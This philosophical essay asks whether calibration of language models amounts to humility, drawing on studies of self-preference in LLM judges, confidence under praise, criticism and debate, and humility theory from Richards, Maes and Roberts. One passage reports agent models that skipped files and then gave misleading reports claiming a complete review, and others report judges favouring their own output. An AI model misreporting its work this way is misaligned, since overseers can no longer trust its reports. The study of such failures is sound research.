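Programming offers a firmer standard, because code either passes a test or fails it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked only at tests that a piece of code had failed and counted how often a judge wrongly said it had passed. GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code by unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 was an excellent judge and rarely made the mistake with other models' code. On a test of whether answers followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, almost all the judges favoured their own answers,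 but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

GPT-5's result need not come from favouritism towards its own work. A programmer who has misunderstood a problem will write the wrong code and then approve it, because she still has the same misunderstanding when she checks it. She would approve a stranger's code with the same mistake just as readily. She would be overrating her work under Flanagan's condition whether the cause was this misunderstanding or favouritism towards her own code.

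Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate these explanations. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse. On a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of being better, and other models' inferior answers about 32.3%. Most of its apparent self-preference was therefore poor judgement, and only 6.8 points depended on whose answer it was. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference exceeded what this control would predict. The models were mostly older ones, and the larger Qwen models still clearly preferred their own answers on some tests.

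In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements, such as a character or a setting, from a list of 200. The models then judged their own and one another's choices. Every element had fixed wording, so no model could favour its own prose. When the models judged without labels, most gave higher average marks to their own choices. This preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

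The researchers then added labels, some of them false. The same choices scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another language model's. The true source of the choices had no detectable effect. For most judges, the labels both raised scores for work presented as their own and lowered scores for work presented as someone else's.

In contrast, Ansari and colleagues found that models favoured their own answers when these were unlabelled, and slightly less when labels showed which model had written each one. The materials may explain the difference, since the medical answers had a style that a judge could prefer, unlike the lists of story elements. The labels also used the models' names rather than "your own", and a model may not connect its commercial name with itself. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation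 of Summaries* (2026) found no clear self-preference in one model, which scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores, although the study could have missed a small bias.

Preferring one's own style is not always a mistake. A novelist who thinks short sentences are best will write them, and will then prefer her own books to many others. Her preference follows from her taste, and she would praise a stranger who wrote the same way just as much. Whether she overrates her books depends on whether short sentences really are better. No outcome can settle that the way a test settles whether code works, so a comparison can be scored only after someone has chosen a standard.

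### What a model is worth

Estimates of importance are even harder to score. If a model fixes a bug in a hospital's booking system, someone can count the appointments it saved, but someone also has to decide how much those appointments matter and how much credit the model deserves. Flanagan's runner has the same problem, because her times show how fast she is but not how much her speed matters.

Calibration is even less useful for judging a model's worth in itself. If a model reports that it is 70% sure it matters morally, researchers cannot count how often such claims turn out to be true, because the model has only one moral status and no later event will reveal what it is. There may still be a correct answer, but calibration cannot measure how close the model is to it.

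Ben-Ze'ev and Statman make this kind of worth central to modesty, since both tie modesty to the belief that people are morally equal. Ben-Ze'ev rejects the view that people can be modest only about good qualities they have, because someone with no accomplishments can also believe in moral equality. Statman adds that modest people must stick to this belief and behave accordingly.

Maes objects that some members of Amnesty International are surely immodest, and that a racist who rejects human equality may sometimes be modest. Statman's practical requirement answers the first point fairly well. A campaigner who defends equal rights but expects colleagues to fetch his coffee believes in equality without living by it. The racist is a harder case, because he might be entirely unassuming about his chess or his job. But it would be odd to call him modest about his own worth when he thinks his birth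 makes him superior to most of humanity. The objection therefore shows only that people can be modest about their talents without believing in equality.

Stephen Hare distinguishes a person's fixed moral worth from her worth as a moral person. Researchers could test a model's view of its own worth in the second sense, because how well it behaves leaves evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research Team asked models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with records of what they had done. The models failed to read every file in 67.9% of the runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because the model either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. If one of these models described itself as a careful and honest reviewer, researchers could tell from the records that it was overrating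 itself.

No such record could show what moral standing a model has. Ben-Ze'ev and Statman write about human beings and don't address whether a language model belongs among the equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their accounts to Kantian ideas about the equal status of all rational agents, which would include a model only if it counted as one. Other philosophers think moral standing depends on the ability to feel pleasure or pain, and there is no agreed test for whether a language model has that ability.

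Suppose one language model says that it matters as much as its user, another says that it doesn't matter at all, and a third says that it doesn't know. The first is overrating itself if language models have no moral standing, and the second is underrating itself if they have the same standing as people. The second model always meets Flanagan's condition, because nobody can overrate themselves by claiming to be worth nothing. If humility requires accuracy, the third model does best for now, because its answer fits the evidence best. But developers can train a model to give any of these answers, so the answer alone is poor evidence of how the model sees itself.

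On equal-worth accounts of humility, accomplishments do not raise anyone's moral standing, so a model that fixes more bugs than any human programmer does not matter more than human programmers because of it. The model could accept this without knowing whether it has any moral standing of its own. Humility seems to depend more on this belief than on a precise estimate of one's own worth, because someone who is unsure how much she matters can still be sure that her talents do not entitle her to look down on others. Calibration tests cannot score this belief, because it is a moral one.

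Someone who thinks humility is only calibration might reply that language models have no sense of their own worth. On this view, they cannot feel superior to anyone or resent an insult, so the part of humility that concerns worth doesn't apply to them, which leaves only the part that can be scored against outcomes.

Even if that is right, confidence in answers is only part of what remains. Qwen3.5-9B gave itself an 88% chance of succeeding at a task it failed 32 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers about three places higher than other judges did. Both are errors of self-assessment that a test of a model's confidence in its answers would not detect. The defender would have to widen the premise to cover abilities and comparisons, and accept that some comparisons have no agreed standard.

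It is also unclear how the defender could know that models have no sense of worth. If she dismisses what a model says about its importance as mere text, she has to explain why its stated confidence isn't mere text too. She could point out that stated confidence predicts which contracts a model accepts, but then she should look for similar evidence about worth, such as whether a model ignores corrections from people it has described as less intelligent. The experiment with labels comes closest to such evidence, since the judges gave higher marks to work they were told was theirs. It shows that the words "your own" can change a model's judgement of the same work, but not that the judges had a sense of their own worth, since they may only have been copying a habit from human writing.

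But if the defender is right that models have no sense of their own worth, then a model avoids one kind of arrogance only because it cannot overrate its worth. A calculator avoids it for the same reason, and nobody calls a calculator humble. The defender could still say that calibration gives a model as much humility as it can have, but that might be much less than people mean when they call someone humble.

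## Keeping a self-estimate steady under pressure

Researchers usually test a model's calibration with neutrally worded questions. But users compliment the model, tell it that it is wrong, ask it to play an expert or set it against a rival, and its confidence may change without any change in its knowledge. On Richards's account, a humble person's view of herself must be firm enough to withstand pressure to think too much of herself. The formula for calibration does not include pressure, so firmness seems to be something that humility requires and calibration leaves out, unless it is itself a kind of calibration.

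A self-estimate is firm if it changes with evidence about oneself and not with praise, rivalry, an assigned role or a wish to impress. A language model, for example, should give the same answer the same confidence whether or not the user has just called the model a genius. But pressure can change how well someone performs. A pianist who always plays worse in front of a large audience should lower her estimate of how well she will play at a concert, but only by as much as her playing gets worse.

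Firmness does not guarantee accuracy, so Richards needs both conditions. A model that reports 95% confidence in every answer, whatever anyone tells it, is perfectly firm even if it is often wrong.

### How the effects of praise and criticism can cancel out

Suppose a model answers 50 hard questions and 50 easy ones. In a neutral conversation, it reports 70% confidence on the hard questions and 90% on the easy ones, and it is right exactly that often. Users then praise it before every hard question and challenge it before every easy one. It gets as many answers right as before, but now reports 80% confidence on every question.

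| Questions | Correct answers | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, with praise | 35 of 50 (70%) | 80% | 10 points too high |
| Easy, with a challenge | 45 of 50 (90%) | 80% | 10 points too low |
| All | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80% | None |

The model is perfectly calibrated over all 100 questions, but it overrates itself by ten points when users praise it and underrates itself by ten when they challenge it.

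These results alone do not show that the model lacks firmness, because a model that couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones and reported 80% in every conversation would produce the same table. A researcher could distinguish the two models by praising them on the easy questions and challenging them on the hard ones. If praise adds ten points and a challenge removes ten, the model that lacks firmness will report 100% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones, while the other will still report 80% on both.

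Richards words his firmness condition to cover only pressure to overrate oneself. A model that loses confidence when a user challenges it has not given in to that pressure, and Flanagan would not count its low estimate against it either. But the model no longer has an accurate view of itself, which Richards required in 1988.

### Calibration within every condition

Someone who thinks humility is only calibration has a good reply to this example. The model looked calibrated because the test mixed two kinds of conversation. She can require calibration within each condition z, such as praise or a challenge:

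P(correct | confidence = p, condition = z) = p

The model in the table fails this test twice. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, only 70% are right under praise and 90% are right under challenge. On this view, firmness is just calibration checked more carefully.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a formal version of the idea in computer science, to prevent algorithms from treating people unfairly. Suppose a bank predicts that everyone in a poor community has the community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its predictions are calibrated for that community, but they harm the members who are very likely to repay. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if it is calibrated, to within a small error, on every one of a chosen collection of groups, which can overlap.

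In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) applied multicalibration to language models. They point out that a model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states while being calibrated overall. To correct such errors, a program rounds the confidence scores to a grid and finds the combination of group and score that contributes most to the error. It shifts those scores by their average error, then repeats the process. The program stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerated error. The corrections also improve the Brier score, apart from a small loss from rounding.

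In the example, the program would lower the confidence of the praised answers from 80% to 70% and raise the challenged answers to 90%, which would improve the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15. Detommaso and colleagues formed their groups by clustering similar questions and having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. A researcher could use the same method to find prompts in which the user flatters the model.

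A model can be calibrated both under praise and in neutral conversations, yet still overrate some answers because of praise. Suppose that in neutral conversations it reports 70% confidence on hard questions and 90% on easy ones, and both figures match its accuracy. When users praise it on equal numbers of hard and easy questions, it reports 80% on all of them. It is still calibrated under praise, because 80% of those answers are right, but it now overrates its answers to the hard questions. The defender therefore needs groups that combine the condition with the kind of question, such as hard questions with praise.

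With those groups, her reply mostly works. If a model is calibrated on hard questions both with and without praise, its average confidence equals its success rate in each case, so praise that doesn't change the success rate can't change the average confidence. Praise could still raise the model's confidence in some hard answers and lower it in others, but she can rule out more of these changes by dividing the questions more finely.

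### Models that play roles, debate and face disagreement

If a model's confidence differs between two conditions and its accuracy does not, it cannot be calibrated in both. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found this pattern when they gave models roles to play. They tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to expert level. Playing an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, each model estimated how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, and it answered them in response to a separate prompt. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy barely changed.

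The researchers also varied the character's race, gender and age. Llama and Claude underrated themselves in all of these roles, but more when playing women than men, and more for characters aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. GPT-4o's estimates varied much less.

These may not have been self-estimates. A model playing a layman may be predicting how a layman would do, and a low number could be a good prediction. If so, its mistake is to then answer the questions as well as it usually does, so the character knows more physics than the model predicted. An actor playing a fool could make the same mistake without changing his opinion of himself.

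Training can give a model a low opinion of itself that persists from one role to another. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained one version of each model on 343 reactions written as if by someone who believes he is incapable. During training, the prompt described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire, first without that prompt and then with one describing a helpful assistant. The trained beliefs still influenced the answers, although the effect shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size.

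In three of the models, the researchers compared the "incapable" version with one trained on the reactions of someone who believes himself capable. When they had to answer, both versions got about the same number of factual questions right. When they could choose "I don't know", the incapable version did so 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. Its low self-estimate is fairly firm, and it would satisfy Flanagan because it is not too high. But the model acquired this estimate from stories with no evidence about its knowledge. The study did not test whether such evidence would change the estimate, so this may be stubbornness instead of the firmness Richards wanted.

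Competition might also inflate a self-estimate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the bets of two well-calibrated opponents should average 50.

| Debate | Average bet after opening speech | Average bet after closing speech |
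|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Between copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Between copies, with the bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 |
| Between copies told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up giving themselves more than a 75% chance of winning. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, but this does not affect the result, because the bets were too high whichever side won. In the debates between copies, making the bets public had no clear effect on the opening bets. This is some evidence that the models were not betting high to impress, although only the opponent saw the bets. When the researchers asked the models to consider why they might lose, the average bet rose by only about three points during the debate.

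The experiment does not show that rivalry caused the rise in confidence, because it had no version without an opponent. Some Claude models also grew more confident during long programming tasks in which they had no rival. The timing of the bets may have contributed, because each model bet after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, and so had always read one more speech for its own side. Failing to allow for the unseen reply is a mistake, but a different one from wanting to win too much.

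Disagreement is harder to classify as pressure, because another person's opinion can be good evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, therefore calculated how much it should matter. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then showed it an answer and a stated accuracy for a second model, which they had invented so that they could make it agree or disagree and set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. They measured how confident Gemma remained in its original answer.

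Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' theorem, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma could not see its original answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence in the original answer would fall to about 37%, below its confidence in the other answer. Agreement moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

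The clearest test of firmness used an adviser who was right 50% of the time. With two possible answers, that is no better than chance, so the advice should have had no effect. But when the adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed its answer if its original confidence was below about 77%.

Gemma made the opposite error when the researchers gave it no advice but let it see its original answer. Its confidence was then 21 points too high, although it had received no new information. The role-playing, debate and advice experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

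### Pressures that nobody has tested

Multicalibration covers only the groups that someone has chosen. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain that protecting every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample, so they consider only reasonably large groups that a particular kind of computation can identify from the available data. So a model could be well calibrated when users praise it and when they challenge it, but overrate itself when a journalist asks how it compares with its rivals.

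Even a familiar kind of pressure can affect a model differently when it is reworded. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared one standard message for pressuring models with 12 alternatives by two writers. On average, three small models gave way less often to the alternatives, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual alternatives ranged from 22 points less effective than the standard message to 8 points more effective. The test used only 23 to 37 questions per model, but a researcher who tried only one message could easily have misjudged how firm these models were.

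A good calibration score on single questions is also a poor guide to calibration later in a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) found that models became much worse calibrated, and more overconfident, after a persuasive follow-up message. In many of the cases where their confidence rose, they had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

The defender could say that "every condition" includes conditions nobody has tested. A model would then be calibrated only if its confidence would match its results under any pressure. By that standard, the runner training alone in the mountains would be badly calibrated even before her week of television interviews.

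But calibration normally describes someone's record so far, and the runner's may be perfect. The broader definition concerns how she would respond to flattery, which is what Richards meant by firmness. The defender has kept the claim that humility is only calibration by including firmness in the definition of calibration.

### Temptation and a formula that corrects the scores

Two people can have equally firm opinions of themselves for different reasons. Suppose a novelist reads a glowing review, feels a strong urge to think herself a genius and talks herself out of it. Another novelist enjoys a similar review but feels no such urge. Neither changes her opinion of her work. Aristotle would say that the first shows self-control and the second has the virtue.

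The resistance to pressure that Richards writes of need not involve a struggle, though the word may suggest one. A wall can resist the wind without struggling. His publisher's summary describes humble people as seeing themselves too clearly to be inclined to exaggerate, which fits the second novelist better. If she is humble, humility does not require feeling temptation and overcoming it. A model could therefore be firm in Richards's sense even if it has no feelings.

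Suppose a programmer finds that praise raises a model's confidence by ten points and adds a filter that subtracts ten whenever it detects praise. The reported confidence is now calibrated under praise, but the filter only hides the inflation from users. The model still inflates its estimate when praised, so it seems no humbler than before.

The novelist with self-control also has an impulse to exaggerate and a way of correcting it, so having these cannot be all that separates the filter from her. She corrects her opinion because she understands that the reviewer's enthusiasm is weak evidence of the book's quality. If he points out a real strength that she had missed, she can think better of her work. The filter would subtract ten points even if the praise came from a mathematician who had just verified the model's proof.

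The advice experiment shows how badly a fixed correction can fail. Before the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues chose a formula that made Gemma's confidence match its accuracy on neutral questions as closely as possible, and they used it throughout. The formula makes the model's confidence less extreme by dividing its raw scores by 3.3 before converting them to probabilities. When Gemma got no advice and could not see its original answer, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of the ideal. Average confidence was 21 points too high when Gemma could see that answer, and 30 points too low when it couldn't and an adviser disagreed.

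A programmer could build a better filter that takes account of who is speaking and what they know. Suppose it responded correctly to all evidence and ignored every pressure, including pressures its designer had never considered. Richards (1992) defines humility as an inclination to keep one's merits in unexaggerated perspective, which gives no obvious reason to deny that such a system would be humble. Someone who thinks a virtue must rest on understanding would want to know how the filter worked. But to tell evidence from flattery in every new situation, it would probably have to do much of what we call understanding.

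### Whether the model has any pride to resist

Richards was thinking of people who want to think well of themselves. A similar wish probably doesn't explain why praise raises a model's confidence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, gave 30 open models classification questions with remarks added to the prompts. Some remarks were flattering ("You are a genius"), some said the model's earlier responses "were totally wrong", and some were irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy").

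Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks about a toaster all raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Vanity could explain the effect of praise but doesn't fit the other two, because criticism usually hurts a vain person's pride and a remark about a toaster doesn't raise her opinion of herself.

Similarly, a model that seems to yield to social pressure may be responding to repeated text rather than deferring to anyone. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models often gave up a correct answer when the prompt repeated a wrong one without attributing it to anyone. They switched 74.7% of the time after six such repetitions and 62.7% of the time when six different speakers gave the wrong answer.

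The best evidence of something like pride comes from Kumaran and colleagues. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its original choice was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it was shown. This difference disappeared when the researchers attributed the original answer to another model. On an easy question about which of two numbers was even, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had put in place of its own, so it was not simply copying the answer it was shown.

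The researchers attribute Gemma's behaviour to a drive for self-consistency, which people also have. Someone may stand by an earlier opinion because she is proud of it, because she assumes she had good reasons for it, or because she dislikes changing her mind. None of these explanations is needed to account for praise, but the last two could explain Gemma's behaviour even if it doesn't have a high opinion of itself.

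If irrelevant text raises a model's confidence about as much as praise does, then staying steady under praise may only be a matter of ignoring irrelevant text. This helps someone who defends the view that humility is only calibration, because the model's steadiness would then be calibration that survives changes in wording. But praise doesn't change a thermometer's reading either. The more of a model's steadiness the defender can explain this way, the less reason she has to call it humility.

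## Whether an accurate self-estimate is enough for humility

Suppose a language model judged its answers, its abilities and its rank among other models correctly, and no amount of praise could change those judgments. Someone who thinks humility is only calibration would call this model humble, on the premise that humility is accurate self-assessment. Philosophers have challenged that premise with examples of people who see themselves accurately but are not humble, and of humble people who are wrong about themselves.

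### Accurate people who are not humble

Maes imagines a philosopher who has written a brilliant book and whom every critic ranks among the greatest in the world. The philosopher agrees and says so. If the critics are right, he is not overrating himself, but most people would find him extremely immodest.

A defender might answer that the accuracy account is about what a person believes, while the philosopher's fault lies in what he says. But people can state their merits without being immodest. If an airliner's pilots fall ill, a passenger who has flown the same aircraft for twenty years ought to say that nobody else on board is as well qualified to land it. The defender therefore still has to explain what is wrong with the philosopher's remark. Maes also describes a lecturer who, after an excellent talk, silently thinks that he deserves a standing ovation. An audience member could think the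 same about him without being immodest. Maes argues that accuracy cannot explain the difference, because if the lecture deserves an ovation, the thought is true whoever has it.

In his own explanation, Maes compares compliments to presents. Suppose a woman gives up her evening to look after a neighbour's children. The neighbour's colleague can suggest giving her a small present, but it would be presumptuous for the woman to suggest it herself, since nobody has a right to a present. Maes thinks nobody has a right to a compliment either, even a deserved one, so a philosopher who praises himself takes something that only other people can give. This also explains why it sounds immodest to call oneself the best snooker player in history, but hardly immodest to mention having won the world championship. Someone who only mentions the win leaves other people to decide whether to admire them.

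Roberts (2017), in *Self-Perception and Humility*, gives an example that does not depend on self-praise. A figure skater wants to dominate the Olympics. She decides that winners have to judge themselves ruthlessly, so she listens carefully to her coach and suppresses the urge to defend herself against his criticism. She learns to see her skating accurately, which helps make her one of the best in the world. But she despises less talented skaters, enjoys their mistakes, and thinks her superiority entitles her to order them about.

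Richards's firmness condition does not obviously exclude the skater, because she has trained herself not to overrate her skating. Roberts points out that she did this to feed her pride.

He still thinks accuracy is related to humility. The coach's corrections hurt the skater's pride, and she had to force herself to accept them. A less proud skater would have found it easier to listen, so humble people should tend to see themselves more accurately than proud people do. On this view, accuracy is evidence of humility because humility tends to produce it, but the two are not the same.

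Whitcomb and colleagues describe someone who knows exactly how good he is at the things he does well but is unaware of his intellectual limitations. This example is easy to answer, because a person who knows only his strengths does not have an accurate view of himself. A historian who has a superb memory for dates but doesn't realise how bad her Latin is will overrate her own translations, so Flanagan need not call her modest.

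Their examples of people who know their own limitations but respond badly to them are harder to answer. A department chair who knows he is terrible at budgets becomes an associate dean, overspends drastically and blames his staff or the recession. A woman who knows she is unreliable at judging people's ages never admits it, and insists she is right whenever the subject comes up. A student accepts that he can't construct an essay or do mathematics beyond simple arithmetic, and doesn't care. A prolific philosopher knows that his arguments are looser than they should be and laughs this off as a cute quirk.

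Of these four, only the dean is wrong about himself, since he denies that his miscalculations caused the overspending. The others' self-estimates could be completely accurate. The student is not a very convincing example, because he seems lazy rather than arrogant. But the woman who insists on judgements she knows to be unreliable is clearly not humble, and she couldn't become humble by correcting her opinion of herself, because it is already right.

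### Humble people who are wrong about themselves

Whitcomb and colleagues also imagine a woman whom people belittled throughout her childhood whenever she showed talent. As an adult, she consistently underrates her strengths. But she wants to learn, knows her limitations and responds to them well. They think she lacks proper pride but not humility.

They offer her as a counterexample to the accuracy views of Flanagan and Richards. But Flanagan's definition allows a modest person to underrate herself, and the wording of Richards's 1992 book seems to as well. She is a counterexample only to views that rule out both underrating and overrating oneself, such as the one in Richards's 1988 article, Emmons's definition of humility, and the claim that a humble language model must be calibrated.

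Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, but checks its work, admits its mistakes and accepts good corrections. If the woman is humble, it is hard to see why the model's low confidence should count against its humility.

Someone who insists on calibration could say that the woman is merely cowed, and that people often mistake this for humility. That would fairly describe someone who kept quiet in meetings for fear of ridicule. It is less plausible for a woman who asks for help when she needs it and is grateful when a colleague finds her mistakes.

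Maes gives the example of an author who tells an interviewer that he is no star or hero. The author says that a million people have bought his book, but that even if the whole world bought it, calling himself a hero would insult people who risk their lives to save others. He is mistaken about his sales, which are only half a million copies, but most of us would still call him modest. This challenges even Flanagan's definition, under which a modest person cannot overestimate their accomplishments.

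Maes does not say where the author got the wrong figure, but the source matters. Suppose the author's publisher sent him a report with a misprint. His mistake would then be blameless, like that of Church's Aaron, who trusted fake reviews of a phone, and he might accept the correct figure without much disappointment. Suppose instead that he had seen the correct figure but preferred the larger one, and repeated it until he believed it. His remark about heroes would then sound much less modest. Since the figure is equally wrong in both cases, the vanity that produced the error must be what counts against his modesty.

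Flanagan could deal with this by forbidding only overestimates that come from wanting to think well of oneself. That seems sensible, but it makes modesty depend on a person's motives as well as the accuracy of her beliefs, and calibration concerns only accuracy.

### What excellence entitles a person to

A defender of the accuracy account can say that the skater's self-assessment is inaccurate because she overrates what her skill entitles her to. She is right about how well she skates, but skating well doesn't give anyone the right to order other people about.

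Roberts makes much of this reply himself. In a passage that Whitcomb and colleagues quote, he and Jay Wood define arrogance as a disposition to infer "some illicit entitlement" from one's supposed superiority, and to think, act and feel accordingly. He makes a related point about envy in his 2017 essay. Hendrika, a musician with a small local reputation, accuses her world-famous sister Silvia of a terrible crime on very weak evidence, and will not admit she was wrong even after losing in court. Her envy makes her feel that Silvia's success lowers her own worth. Roberts calls this a distortion, because human worth does not depend on such comparisons. He concludes that humility does rule out the kind of inaccurate self-perception found in the vices of pride.

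*What is Humility?* develops this idea into a "Qualified Accuracy Account". On this account, a humble person can know that she is exceptional, but she does not draw illicit conclusions from it about what she may do or demand. A remarkably skilled doctor may legitimately infer from his skill that he should have the best equipment in the hospital, but not that he may treat other people with disrespect.

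The reply also works for Maes's philosopher. If nobody has a right to a compliment, he is wrong to claim one, even though he is right about his book. Maes objected that if a person who praises himself were overestimating his merit, other people who praised him would be overestimating it too. But a critic who calls the book brilliant is right about its quality and claims no compliment for herself.

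Tiberius and Walker (1998), in *Arrogance*, reject the similar reply that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was right about his chess but wrong to think himself superior as a person. They answer that some arrogant people really do surpass most others by the usual standards of a good human life. Mr Darcy in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* is intelligent, handsome, educated and wealthy, and the neighbours who find him arrogant value these qualities. Tiberius and Walker conclude that arrogance lies in how a person relates to others, particularly in treating relationships as hierarchies. For example, when Henry Kissinger was a young professor at Harvard, he made students call weeks in advance for a fifteen-minute appointment and then kept them waiting for hours.

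They contrast him with the tennis player Martina Hingis, who called some of her own shots "just amazing" after winning the US Open. They tentatively judge her self-confident rather than arrogant, because she had made friends with many of the players she regularly beat. Unlike Roberts's skater, she did not seem to regard them as her inferiors.

Tiberius and Walker's objection works against the claim that arrogant people overrate their excellence. It is less effective against the claim that they overrate what their excellence entitles them to, because Tiberius and Walker themselves say that the arrogant person believes others owe him special deference and have nothing to offer him. He is usually wrong on both counts. They remark that even Kissinger's secretary had something to teach him, namely that he behaved childishly and lost his temper too quickly.

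The reply fails for people who know they have no right to act as they do. Suppose the skater knows she has no right to order the others about, but does it because she enjoys watching them obey. She is right about both her skating and her entitlements, yet she is no humbler than before. A defender could insist that she must secretly believe she is entitled to do this, but if bad behaviour always proves a hidden false belief, no example could count against the account, and calling a self-assessment "accurate" would only be another way of calling the person humble.

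The account would also be too broad if it covered every mistaken claim to an entitlement. A man who pushes into a queue because he is in a hurry takes a place he has no right to, but he may be merely inconsiderate. Roberts and Wood's definition avoids this because it covers only entitlements people infer from their superiority. With that restriction, the widened account describes something recognisable as humility and explains most of the examples.

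But judging whether people are accurate about their entitlements requires a moral view about what they may demand of each other. Still accepts this and bases the account on the assumption that everyone has equal moral worth, which a calibration test can't check. So anyone who defends the accuracy account this way can't also claim that accuracy is only calibration.

Other accounts suggest that the skater lacks something other than accurate beliefs. Roberts and Wood emphasize an unusually low concern for one's own status. *Humility and Ethical Development* defines humility as not prizing superiority over others, which would explain what is wrong with the skater's pleasure in her rivals' mistakes. *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open Minded* distinguishes intellectual arrogance from overconfidence and argues that an arrogant thinker's ego distracts him. Whitcomb and colleagues hold that intellectual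 humility is paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them, which means admitting them, caring about them and regretting them without becoming hostile.

Accounts that explain humility as a low concern for status also face counterexamples. Whitcomb and colleagues imagine a Professor P, who is so absorbed in philosophy that he never thinks about status but who tries to cover up or explain away his mistakes. His case shows that a low concern for status is not enough for humility.

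The skater raises a similar problem for Whitcomb and colleagues, who extend their view to humility in general. She pays attention to her faults as a skater, accepts her coach's criticism and works hard to improve. Whitcomb and colleagues could reply that her contempt for her rivals is another fault, and that she does not own it. Defenders of the accuracy account reply in much the same way when they say that she has misjudged her entitlements. On both accounts, she is arrogant because she has failed to face something about herself.

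### Flat assertions from a calibrated model

A language model can behave like the woman who insists on judgements she knows to be unreliable. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that calibration is not humility, because a model can be calibrated without showing users how confident it is. In one example, a model answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets exactly 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every reply as "The answer is X", and users who trust these replies will be wrong 30% of the time.

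DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer fluent, complete answers, so this method can reward a model for sounding sure. The paper bases this explanation on earlier research and reports no new experiments.

DeVilling treats humility as a virtue of communication that requires speakers to assert things only as strongly as the evidence allows. A humble model would state an answer plainly if its confidence was above 90%, qualify it between 60% and 80%, and emphasize its uncertainty below 60%. Similarly, according to an OUPblog post about arrogance, people who present a claim as true owe it to their audience to be sincere and to have good reasons for it.

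Someone who thinks humility is only calibration can agree with all of this and say that the model's assertions need calibrating. To most readers, "The answer is X" expresses near certainty. If it conveys 95% confidence and the model is right 70% of the time, its assertions are overconfident by 25 points, whatever its hidden probabilities are. Researchers could test this by asking readers how likely each answer is to be right.

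DeVilling's proposal is very close to this reply. The proposal is to divide how confidently a model expresses a claim by how much evidence supports it. A ratio near 1 means the two match, a much higher ratio means the model is overconfident, and a much lower one means it is underconfident. DeVilling describes the aim as "epistemic calibration". How to measure the evidence is still an unsolved problem.

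The reply deals well with the trivia example, and it avoids a mistake that DeVilling makes about weather forecasts. DeVilling compares a forecaster whose 60% predictions of rain come true 60% of the time with one who says "It might rain" when her confidence is low, and thinks only the second respects the public's need to know how uncertain the forecast is. But if the first forecaster announces the 60%, she tells the public more about her uncertainty than the second does.

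Calibrated assertions can still leave out important doubts. DeVilling imagines a student who asks a model what caused the Bronze Age collapse. The model gives 40% to invasions by the Sea Peoples, 30% to climate change, 20% to systems collapse and 10% to other theories. If it told her only that it was 40% sure the Sea Peoples were responsible, the assertion could be calibrated, but she would not learn that the model rated climate change nearly as likely, or that historians disagree. The model could report all four figures, but a student who had to write an essay would also need to know why historians favour each theory. Unlike its calibration, how much a model should disclose depends partly on what the listener needs.

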